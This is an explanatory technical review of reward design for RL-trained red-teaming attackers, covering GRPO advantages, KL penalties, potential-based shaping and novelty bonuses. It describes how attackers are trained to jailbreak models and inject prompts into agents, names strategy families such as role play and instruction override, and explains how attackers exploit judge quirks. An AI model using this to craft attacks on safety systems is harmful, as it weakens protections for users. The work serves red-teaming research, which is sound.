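# How reward shaping biases which failures automated red-teaming agents find

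## How a red-teaming agent is trained and rewarded

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, from which it spread to computer security, airport security and eventually language models. The paper compares benchmark testing to running a fixed suite of software tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. By that comparison, a red team that keeps finding the same bug is no longer doing most of its job, even if it finds the bug reliably.

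Human testers can write only a limited number of attacks, so researchers have also trained one language model to attack another since Perez and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022. They use reinforcement learning, in which the attacking model tries an attack, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The attacking model therefore becomes good at whatever the scoring rule rewards. The question here is whether the choice of scoring rule also affects which of the other model's failures are found.

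### One pass of the loop

The red-teaming agent, or attacker, is a model that learns to write inputs that make another model fail. The target is the model under attack, which researchers usually call the defender if they train it at the same time as the attacker. The judge is a classifier or language model that scores the target's response.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, logged every stage of such a loop, which makes it a convenient example. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini-instruct, and the judge was the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard benchmark for attacks of this sort. One pass went like this:

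1. The attacker received a goal, meaning a harmful behaviour to draw out of the target. There were 96 goals, all from a public list named AdvBench. The attacker's instructions contained no descriptions or examples of attack strategies, so it had to find its own way in.
2. It wrote 16 attacks for each goal, 1,536 in total.
3. The target answered every attack.
4. The judge read each answer and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure.
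5. The training algorithm compared the 16 scores for each goal with one another and adjusted the attacker's weights, so that attacks above their group's average became more likely and attacks below it less likely.

The updated attacker then started again on the same 96 goals. After 24 passes it had written almost 37,000 attacks. In some of Tava's runs, the target also trained on the successful attacks after every second pass. In one run, the target stayed fixed.

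In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the attacker holds a conversation of up to five turns and sees each reply before writing its next message. Each turn gets its own score, and the conversation stops early once a score passes 0.9.

*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) puts the attacker's objective in symbols. With $x$ for the goal, $y$ for the attack, $z$ for the target's response and $R$ for the reward, training looks for the attacker $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

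$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y,z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right).$$

The first term is the average reward, which includes no incentive for variety. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, which grows as the attacker's output distribution moves away from that of its starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty keeps the attacker near the starting model's spread of outputs, but researchers tend to make it very small or drop it. Tava set $\beta$ to 0.005. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, removed the penalty because it slowed the attacker's progress, and *Red-Bandit* (2025) leaves it out to save computation.

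The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of test goals, on which the attack succeeds. These two shares can differ greatly, so an ASR is hard to interpret without its counting rule. Tava tested each attacker on 26 further goals, with eight attacks per goal, always against the original, untrained target. Before training, 4.3% of the 208 attacks succeeded. The first attack succeeded for 3.8% of the goals, and at least one of the eight succeeded for 23%. After 24 passes, the same three figures were 84%, 96% and 100% for the attacker whose target had trained alongside it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report the percentage of goals for which the target gives a harmful response.

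### How scores become an update

The algorithm in step 5 is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), with which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a well-known reasoning model. It scores each attempt against the others made for the same goal. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

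where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely next time, a negative one less likely, and the size sets how hard the push is.

Take a group of eight attacks of which two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one of the eight succeeds, that attack gets about +2.65, so a lone winner receives a stronger individual push than either of a pair. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which comes out slightly larger. In the course documentation of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, eight attempts with four successes have a deviation of 0.53 instead of 0.5, and advantages of ±0.94 instead of ±1.)

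If all eight attacks fail, every reward is 0, so each reward's difference from the mean and the standard deviation are also 0. The formula then gives 0/0, and Bullwinkel and colleagues, like Tava, set the advantage to zero. The group contributes nothing to the update, even though one attack may have come very close while the other seven were gibberish. A group in which all eight succeed also contributes nothing, so if a single trick works every time on some goal, the attacker has no incentive to try anything else on that goal.

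Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how much a group teaches when rewards are 0 or 1. With $k$ successes among $G$ attempts, the update equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\left(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}\right),$$

where $\bar s_{+}$ is the average direction in weight space that makes the successful attempts more likely and $\bar s_{-}$ is the same for the failed ones. The multiplier is largest for an even split and vanishes at $k = 0$ and $k = G$. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a silent group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight that is about 66% when one attack in twenty works, and 92% when one in a hundred does.

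These rates are realistic. An earlier study with the same models, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), recorded a training success rate of about 4% over the first three updates. With groups of 16, the formula predicts that half the groups would be silent if all goals were equally hard. The actual share was about 61%, and a higher share is expected when some goals are much harder than others. By the end of training, the silent share had fallen to 11%.

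Early in training, the attacker learns almost entirely from goals and ways of asking that already worked occasionally before training began. This biases it toward finding some failures over others, even if the judge never makes a mistake. Wen and colleagues found that the attacker can stop learning altogether against well-defended targets.

### Sparse, dense and proxy rewards

The 0-or-1 reward in these examples is a sparse reward. A dense reward is graded, so it can also distinguish between failed attempts. Suppose again that all eight attacks fail, but the judge scores the responses from 0 to 1, giving 0.3 to two of them and 0.1 to the other six. The mean is 0.15, the standard deviation is about 0.087, and the advantages are +1.73 for the two better attempts and −0.58 for the rest.

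These numbers are the same as those from the group with two real successes, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. GRPO therefore pushes the attacker as hard toward two faint near-misses as toward two complete breaks. If the 0.3s reflect real progress, the attacker learns something it would otherwise have missed, but if they reflect a quirk of the judge, it learns that quirk as strongly as it would learn a real success.

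Reward shaping adds terms to a reward to guide or speed up learning, most often to make a sparse reward dense. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) gives an attacker a reward of 1 when the environment confirms that the target carried out the forbidden action. It adds as much as 1 more based on a language model's rating of how coherent the attack's strategy is, regardless of the outcome, and multiplies the sum by penalties for problems such as gibberish. *TRAP* (2026) starts with a graded evaluator score and adds bonuses for getting near the success boundary and for succeeding within the first few queries. *Learning to Inject*, by Chen, Zhang and Tramer, replaces a yes-or-no signal that random attempts almost never trigger with a learned reward that compares candidates.

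A proxy reward is a measurable score that stands in for the failure the tester cares about. People confuse proxy rewards with dense ones because most dense rewards in this field are proxies, but density is about how finely a reward grades attempts, not what it measures. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) compares a dense proxy with a sparse one. Both use the cosine similarity between the target's response and a reference answer, which measures how closely the two texts' embeddings point in the same direction. An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder computes to represent a text's meaning. The dense reward is the average similarity, while the sparse reward is 1 if the similarity exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Both are proxies because a response can resemble the reference answer and still be useless to a criminal.

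Five signals account for most of the rewards in this literature.

- Toxicity probability is the oldest. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, still use it, though they describe it as dense but noisy.
- Similarity to a reference answer goes back at least to *RL-JACK* (2024), where the reference comes from a model without safety training.
- Judge ratings come either as the plain verdict in Tava's loop or as a rubric score. The rubric of Bullwinkel and colleagues multiplies its criteria together, so that a response has to be on topic and also either harmful or detailed before it earns much.
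- Verified tool calls apply to agents, meaning models that act through tools such as email or a file system. The usual attack on them is prompt injection, an instruction hidden in outside data that diverts an agent from its user's task. Wen and colleagues check by parsing text whether the agent performed the injected action with the right parameters.
- They also train against an easy target and a hard one together and reward the attacker for the (weighted) fraction it beats.

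| Signal | What it measures | Sparse or dense | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability | A classifier's estimate that the response is toxic | Dense | Kwon and colleagues |
| Similarity to a reference answer | How close the response lies, in embedding space, to a harmful answer prepared in advance | Dense, or sparse with a threshold | *RL-JACK* |
| Judge rating | How well the response meets a written standard of harmful compliance | Either | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
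| Verified tool call | Whether the agent took the injected action with the right parameters | Sparse | Wen and colleagues |
| Fraction of several targets beaten | How many targets fall to the same attack | Graded in steps | Wen and colleagues |

A verified tool call measures failure most directly, because it records what the target agent did and doesn't depend on a judgment about a text. The fraction of targets beaten is similarly direct when tool calls decide each success, so a reward can give partial credit and still be based on real failures. But partial credit for beating the easy target is only a proxy for progress against the hard one, and that progress may not transfer.

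### Diversity, coverage and the question

Verma and colleagues note that earlier surveys sort attacks either by the kind of risk, such as hate speech or privacy leakage, or by the method of attack. Something close to that division is needed here. A failure class is a group of failures that share a cause or a kind of harm, however differently the inputs are worded. A strategy is the way an attack works on the target, as distinct from its wording. Tava's earlier study sorts successful attacks into seven families of strategy:

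- hypothetical framing
- format transformation
- instruction override
- contextual manipulation
- role play
- obfuscation
- claims of authority

One strategy can open many kinds of harm, and several strategies may all exploit a single underlying weakness.

Mode collapse occurs when the attacker converges on a few kinds of output although others would also succeed. Maximizing average reward encourages this. Suppose one attack earns 0.90 on average and a hundred others, which exploit different weaknesses, each earn 0.85. The attacker gets the highest average reward by writing the first attack every time. If all the attacks earned exactly the same, repeating one would not lower the average reward, so the attacker would have no incentive to recover variety it had lost by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacker settle on a narrow set of framings in this way.

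A collapse can reduce the variety of strategies or of harms, depending on the set-up. When an attacker is given a fixed list of goals, the harms it pursues are set in advance, but it can succeed on every goal with a single strategy. Tava's 100% figure is compatible with that. Kwon and colleagues give their attacker one standing instruction and no separate goals, so it is also free to choose the harm, and a collapse can drop whole kinds of harm from the results.

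Diversity is a property of the attacks an attacker has found, so anyone can compute it from those attacks. Coverage is the share of the target's failure classes that the attacker has found, and it is hard to measure because nobody knows how many classes a real model has. Either can be high while the other is low. A thousand rewordings of one trick can look diverse, while four plain templates might reach four separate weaknesses.

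Measured diversity also depends on the metric. In Tava's tracing study, when the target was trained alongside the attacker, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal fell to 55% of its starting value. The overlap in three-word sequences hardly changed, so by that measure the attacks were about as varied as before. Yet in the last four passes, 83% to 88% of the training attacks opened with the same four words. Tava measures coverage in neither study, and states in the earlier one that human-judged strategy coverage is missing.

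This leaves open whether the reward causes an attacker to find some failure classes and miss others and, if it does, what testers should change. The literature offers five views. Not all of these views conflict, since some concern the cause and others the remedy.

- The proxy score selects the failures: an attacker finds the ones its score registers and passes over harms that the score rates low.
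- Dense feedback reaches failures that a sparse reward misses, because credit for partial progress leads the attacker to places where random attempts almost never succeed.
- Reward maximisation narrows the search whatever the signal, so even a perfect judge would leave the attacker repeating a few winners.
- Attackers should be paid for novelty, through a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier or parallel ones.
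- Attackers should not maximise the success score at all, and should instead learn, for instance, to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward.

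## What reward-shaping theory guarantees and what it leaves open

All five views concern what happens when a tester adds terms to a success reward or replaces that reward with another score. Reinforcement learning researchers were studying such changes long before anyone trained one language model to attack another. Their central theorem identifies the terms a designer can add without changing which behaviour is best, but it covers only part of red teaming.

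### The potential-based theorem

Extra reward can easily backfire. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a boat-racing game agent that earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and failed at the race.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced several well-known failures of this kind to a single feature of the added rewards. The paper uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. In a multi-turn attack, the state $s$ is the conversation so far, the action is the attacker's next message, and the new state $s'$ is the conversation after the target has replied. The agent's policy, the rule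 by which it chooses actions, is here the attacker model itself.

The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. By the theorem, adding this term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential is. Ng and colleagues also showed the converse, that any other kind of added term can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

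The reason is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it out for an episode that starts in state $s_0$ and stops in state $s_N$. If the original rewards are $r_0, \dots, r_{N-1}$, the shaped total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

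Without discounting, the shaping rewards along a path add up to the last potential minus the first, because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. Over three steps, the sum is $(\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+(\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+(\Phi_3-\Phi_2)=\Phi_3-\Phi_0$. An agent that returns to its starting state therefore gains no net shaping reward.

Of the two terms left over, $\Phi(s_0)$ does not affect which policy is best, because the agent has not yet acted when the episode starts. The other term, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, depends on where the episode stops, which the agent's actions influence. In tasks that end, the guarantee therefore also requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops.

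Grześ uses an example with two final states to show how nonzero potentials at final states can mislead an agent. One state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first yields $100+10\gamma$ and entering the second yields $1000\gamma$, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ also points out that a fixed step limit makes every state in which time can run out a final state. Such a state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it.

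*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reviews extensions of the result since 1999. The original proof covered tasks that run forever or end in one absorbing state. Later proofs extended it to potentials that change over time, which matters to a tester who updates the judge during training. Others extended it to games between several learners, such as an attacker and a defender that train together. In these games, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing alone. However, Grześ found that a non-zero final potential can create a new equilibrium in these games too.

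### An attacker that lingers

An example with invented numbers shows how the theorem can help a red team. An attacker has up to five turns, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' set-up, and a judge scores each of the target's replies from 0 to 1. A success scores 1.0 and ends the conversation. There is no discounting, which is realistic, since Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma = 1$.

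Attack A gets a half-compliant reply, worth 0.5, on each of five turns and never succeeds. Attack B gets one such reply and then succeeds on the second turn, which is worth 1. If the reward is the sum of the judge's scores, A earns 2.5 and B earns 1.5, so training favours the attack that fails. Three half-compliant replies would already match B's reward.

In this example, the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the potential is the judge's score of the latest reply. The potential is 0 before the first message and returns to 0 when the conversation ends for any reason.

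| Turn | A: summed scores | A: success plus shaping | B: summed scores | B: success plus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 + (0.5 − 0) = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 + (0.5 − 0) = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 + (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | 1.0 | 1 + (0 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 + (0 − 0.5) = −0.5 | – | – |
| Total | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The attacker receives a positive shaping reward for its progress on the first turn, zero while it stays where it is, and a negative reward of the same size at the end. These shaping rewards cancel, so the totals equal the success rewards, 0 for A and 1 for B.

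Designers can easily forget to set the potential to zero when an episode ends at the turn limit. If they set it to zero only after a success, a strategy that always ends on a near-miss rated 0.9 earns 0.9. A strategy that succeeds four times in five and otherwise meets a flat refusal earns 0.8 on average, so the attacker would learn to stop just short of success.

One simpler way to rank B above A is to reward only the best score in the conversation, which gives A 0.5 and B 1.0. But this still rewards failed attempts, so a reliable near-miss could again have a higher expected reward than an uncertain success.

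### Where red-teaming rewards fall outside the theorem

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes additive shaping, which supplements a task's own reward, from reward replacement. The theorem applies only to additive shaping. Most of the scores used to train attackers are replacements. A toxicity probability, a similarity to a reference answer or a rubric rating is the whole reward, so there is no separate success reward whose optimal policies could be preserved. If the score undervalues some kind of harm, the optimal attacker for that score will undervalue it too.

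Adding a term to a real success reward preserves the guarantee only if the term is a difference of potentials. The attacker in *David vs. Goliath* earns 1 for a confirmed success and up to 1 more for the coherence of its strategy, whether or not the attack works. Without the reward's penalties, a strategy that always succeeds but has a coherence rating of 0.2 would average 1.2, while one that succeeds half the time with a rating of 0.9 would average 1.4. The bonus may well help the attacker learn, but it also steers the attacker towards failures that a coherent-looking plan can reach.

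Rewriting every dense score as a potential would achieve nothing for an attacker trained as in Tava's loop, with one total score per attack. The shaping terms telescope, so correct shaping changes the total of every attack on a goal by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. A group in which every attack fails would still provide no training signal. Single-message attacks have the same problem because they have no intermediate turn at which to give credit.

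Potential-based shaping can help only an algorithm that assigns credit turn by turn and also counts the rewards of later turns, so that the deduction at the end of an attack affects the credit given to earlier messages. Dense rewards help GRPO that scores whole attacks because they change the total rewards. For such an attacker, a score that separates one failed attack from another always changes the objective, so the tester has to justify it on grounds other than the shaping guarantee.

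Yang and colleagues warn that every additional shaping term gives the model one more thing to exploit. They say developers commonly use such terms in language models for response length, format, style, readability and progress through a chain of steps. None of these is the same as success at the task, and a bonus for any of them can favour attacks that have that property.

### Many optimal attackers and a limited budget

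Even where the theorem applies in full, it preserves the set of optimal policies without selecting among them. If role play and format transformation both break the target every time, an attacker that uses only one of them is as good under a 0-or-1 reward as an attacker that mixes them, and correct shaping keeps them equally good. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a tester will find both weaknesses.

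The theorem also describes only the best policy, not how the agent learns it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action will bring in each state. One agent receives potential-based shaping. The other receives none, but its initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates throughout training, so this kind of shaping is equivalent to changing the initial estimates. When an agent has to reach a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the time it takes to get there even once exponential in the number of states and actions. Optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time if the environment is deterministic.

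GRPO keeps no such estimates, so the equivalence applies to attackers only as an analogy, but it still matters because training runs are short. Suppose a potential rises gradually on the way to one failure class and stays flat on the way to another, where the target refuses until it suddenly gives in. A short run may find only the first class, even though both earn the same true reward.

### Novelty bonuses in potential form

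A novelty bonus is an obvious way to push an agent away from familiar behavior, but it is usually not a difference of potentials. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that this is true of two exploration bonuses, E3B and NovelD, which may therefore change the optimal policy. Forbes and colleagues describe the classic failure, in which an agent rewarded for visiting places where it can't predict what comes next becomes "addicted" to a screen that flashes random images.

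Forbes and colleagues devised a conversion that works for most such bonuses. The agent receives its bonus at every step but the last, when it loses the accumulated amount, adjusted for discounting. The proof assumes that the bonus at each step does not depend on later actions. A second version subtracts the average bonus from each step's bonus. Without this subtraction, the agent learns from the large final deduction that states near the end of an episode are bad, which is unhelpful when the goal is one of them. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) later gave a more general form and proved that it includes every potential-based method that preserves the optimum.

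They tested both versions in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned 1 for the goal and nothing otherwise, and the novelty bonus shrank each time it revisited a state. An episode could last at most 640 steps. With the largest bonus they tried:

| Reward | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average steps per episode at the end |
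|---|---|---|
| Converted bonus, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Converted bonus, average not subtracted | Never | 634.7 |
| No bonus | Never | 634.8 |

The agent with the ordinary bonus reached the goal, but by a longer route, as one would expect if the bonus rewards wandering. The two converted bonuses carry the same guarantee, yet one gave the best result in the table and the other did no better than no bonus. With a much smaller bonus and heavier discounting, all four agents learned the task, and the one with the ordinary bonus learned fastest. So the guarantee alone is a poor predictor of what an agent will find before training stops.

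The conversion has a more basic limitation for red teaming, because a bonus that the attacker always loses again later can help it find a new failure but can't make a varied attacker score higher than a repetitive one. A tester who wants the trained attacker to produce varied attacks needs a bonus that changes which policy is optimal.

That happens in a prominent attempt to apply potential-based novelty to language models, despite a proof to the contrary. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called DIVER to train models on mathematics problems, not attacks. The model writes eight solutions to each problem and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. DIVER measures how much a solution differs from the other seven, either by the overlap in word sequences or by the share of its formulas that appear in none of the others.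 It uses this diversity $d$ as the potential and adds $\gamma d(s') - d(s)$ to the reward at every step.

The sum telescopes as before, and because the bare question has a diversity of zero, it reduces to $\gamma^T d$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $d$ is the diversity of the finished solution. Hu and colleagues present this as a convenience, since unfinished solutions don't need to be scored, and state a theorem that the optimal policies don't change. But the episode ends at the finished solution, whose diversity is generally not zero, so the term fails Grześ's condition. With their weight of 0.1 on diversity and no discounting, two correct solutions with diversities of 0.2 and 0.6 earn 1.02 and 1.06, whereas without the diversity term both would earn 1. The diversity of a solution also depends on the seven others in its group, so it isn't a fixed property of the state.

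DIVER's bonus works because its final potential is not zero, a case the proof does not cover. If the final potential were zero, the bonus would vanish from the totals that GRPO compares, and DIVER would be ordinary GRPO.

Simpler precautions protect correctness in DIVER. Hu and colleagues give the bonus only to correct solutions, cap the diversity score at 0.65 and lower the bonus's weight as training goes on. A correct solution therefore receives a reward between 1 and 1.065, and a wrong one receives 0. Restricting the bonus to correct solutions was essential. When they rewarded diversity in all solutions, or only in wrong ones, test performance fell severely and the solutions became extremely long, since long texts have more room to differ. A length penalty shortened the solutions but did not fix the poor accuracy.

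Even a diversity bonus of at most 0.065 can have a large effect when all eight solutions are correct. The small differences in diversity are then the only differences in reward, and GRPO scales them up to full-sized advantages. A group that would otherwise have contributed no training signal now pushes the model towards its more unusual solutions. The same happens to an attacker with a trick that always works, since its attempts differ only in their bonus.

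Both versions of DIVER modestly outperformed GRPO with looser limits on each update. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they averaged 42.3 and 43.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 40.7 for GRPO. The measure closest to coverage is the share of problems a model solves at least once in many tries. With 1,024 tries on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, Hu and colleagues report 86.7% (26 problems) for DIVER and 76.7% (23 problems) for the GRPO baseline. The untrained model solved 24. A few competition problems are weak evidence about failure classes, and wrong answers in mathematics are much easier to recognise than useless attacks.

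### How a KL penalty divides attacks between failure classes

The shaping theorem doesn't say how often an attacker will use each of several equally good attacks. The KL penalty does, at least for an attacker that has finished learning. With $r(y)$ for the reward of attack $y$, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and the goal held fixed, the objective from the previous section is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}, \qquad \sum_y\pi(y)=1.$$

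*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

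where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The trained attacker is the starting model with each attack's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) confirms that there is no other optimum, because any policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible value of $J$ by exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$.

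With a KL penalty, correct potential-based shaping preserves the exact mix of attacks, not just the set of optimal policies. It shifts the reward of every attack on a given goal by the same constant, which cancels when the attack probabilities are normalized by $Z$.

For two attacks $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels and

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

The same holds for two failure classes if all attacks within a class earn the same reward. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of the starting model's successful attacks fall into one class and 10% into the other. Both classes are real failures that the tester would want to know about.

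| Reward for the common class | Reward for the rare class | $\beta$ | Final share of the common class | Final share of the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Any above 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

When both classes earn the same success reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio between them stays where it started. The attacker can still become very good. If only 4% of its attacks succeed at first and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of success by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which raises the success rate to 99.9% but leaves the two classes at nine to one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces collapse to the objective's optimum, which can itself be concentrated on few kinds of output when regularisation is weak and rewards are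 equal.

If the common class has a proxy score of 0.6 and the rare class 0.9, the difference in scores largely determines which attacks the attacker produces. At $\beta = 0.1$ the gap of 0.3 multiplies the rare class's odds by $e^3 \approx 20$, and at $\beta = 0.05$ by $e^6 \approx 403$. In the second case, a tester who draws 16 attacks from the trained attacker has only about a 30% chance of seeing any from the class that originally made up nine tenths of successes. That class is rarely sampled because the judge scored it lower, even though both classes are real failures.

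The effect of a reward gap depends on its size relative to $\beta$. The rare class needs a reward advantage of $\beta\ln 9$ to become as likely as the common one, which is 0.22 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 0.011 at Tava's setting of 0.005. A judge is unlikely to score different kinds of harm consistently enough to avoid a bias of 0.01. GRPO makes the policy even more sensitive to such biases because it divides the reward by its standard deviation but not the penalty. The effective $\beta$ is then roughly the nominal $\beta$ times that standard deviation, which is at most 0.15 for scores of 0.6 and 0.9.

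*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a general version for strategies, defined as groups of outputs that a training update strengthens or weakens together. Once the gap between the best and second-best strategy is large enough relative to $\beta$, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on the best one. In the two-class example, a gap of 6.8 times $\beta$ gives the rare class 99% of the probability.

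*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output that the starting model could produce keeps a probability above zero. That is true but of little use to a red team, because the probability can be too small for an attack ever to be sampled. With the scores above and $\beta = 0.005$, the formula gives the common class a share of about $8\times10^{-26}$.

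At $\beta = 0$ the formula no longer applies, and the objective is the average reward. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.9, the optimal attacker uses only the rare class. If both classes earn 1, every split between them is optimal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximising reward alone unavoidably collapses a language model's distribution.

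Which split results from equal rewards then depends on how training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised learner that picks outcomes directly and improves in infinitely small steps. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

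Suppose 90% of attacks still fail, 9% succeed through the common class and 1% through the rare one. The average reward is 0.1, so both classes have an advantage of $a = 0.9$. But the common class gets a push of $0.09\times0.9=0.081$ and the rare one only $0.01\times0.9=0.009$. The common class's lead widens because the attacker tries it more often, even though the rewards are equal. The drift slows as failed attacks disappear and both advantages shrink towards zero. Sinha and colleagues propose removing this drift by changing the objective so that each outcome's share settles in proportion to its reward.

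A very small penalty may have almost no effect in a short run. In theory, any $\beta$ above zero preserves the nine-to-one split under equal rewards, but the pull back towards that split weakens as $\beta$ shrinks. Tava's attacker had such a penalty and earned the same reward for every success, yet most of its attacks came to share one opening.

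## The view that the proxy score selects the failures

When the KL penalty is small, a modest difference in score between failure classes can make an attacker produce one class almost exclusively. On this view, such differences largely determine which failures a tester sees. Some of the clearest evidence comes from simulations of self-driving cars, where researchers can replay a crash and see who caused it.

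### Crashes that a test reward prefers

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to make a simulated system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) extended the method from aircraft to cars. In the simulation, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing while a search algorithm, serving as the attacker, controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the amount of noise in the car's sensors. The algorithm searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

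Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used this reward:

$$R(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure}\\ -\alpha-\beta\,\mathcal{D}(r_v,r_p) & \text{if time runs out without a failure}\\ -\mathcal{M}(a\mid s) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

$\mathcal{D}(r_v,r_p)$ is the distance between the car and the pedestrian. $\mathcal{M}(a\mid s)$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the chosen movements and sensor noise lie from the average, relative to their normal variation. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 10,000 and 1,000. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.

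A run that ends with the pedestrian 5 metres from the car therefore receives a final penalty of 15,000, and one that ends 2 metres away receives 12,000. Unusual events along the way add further penalties. The distance term gives the search partial credit for getting close. A failure avoids the final penalty, so in practice any failure scores higher than any near miss. Between two failures, the one whose events were less unusual scores higher.

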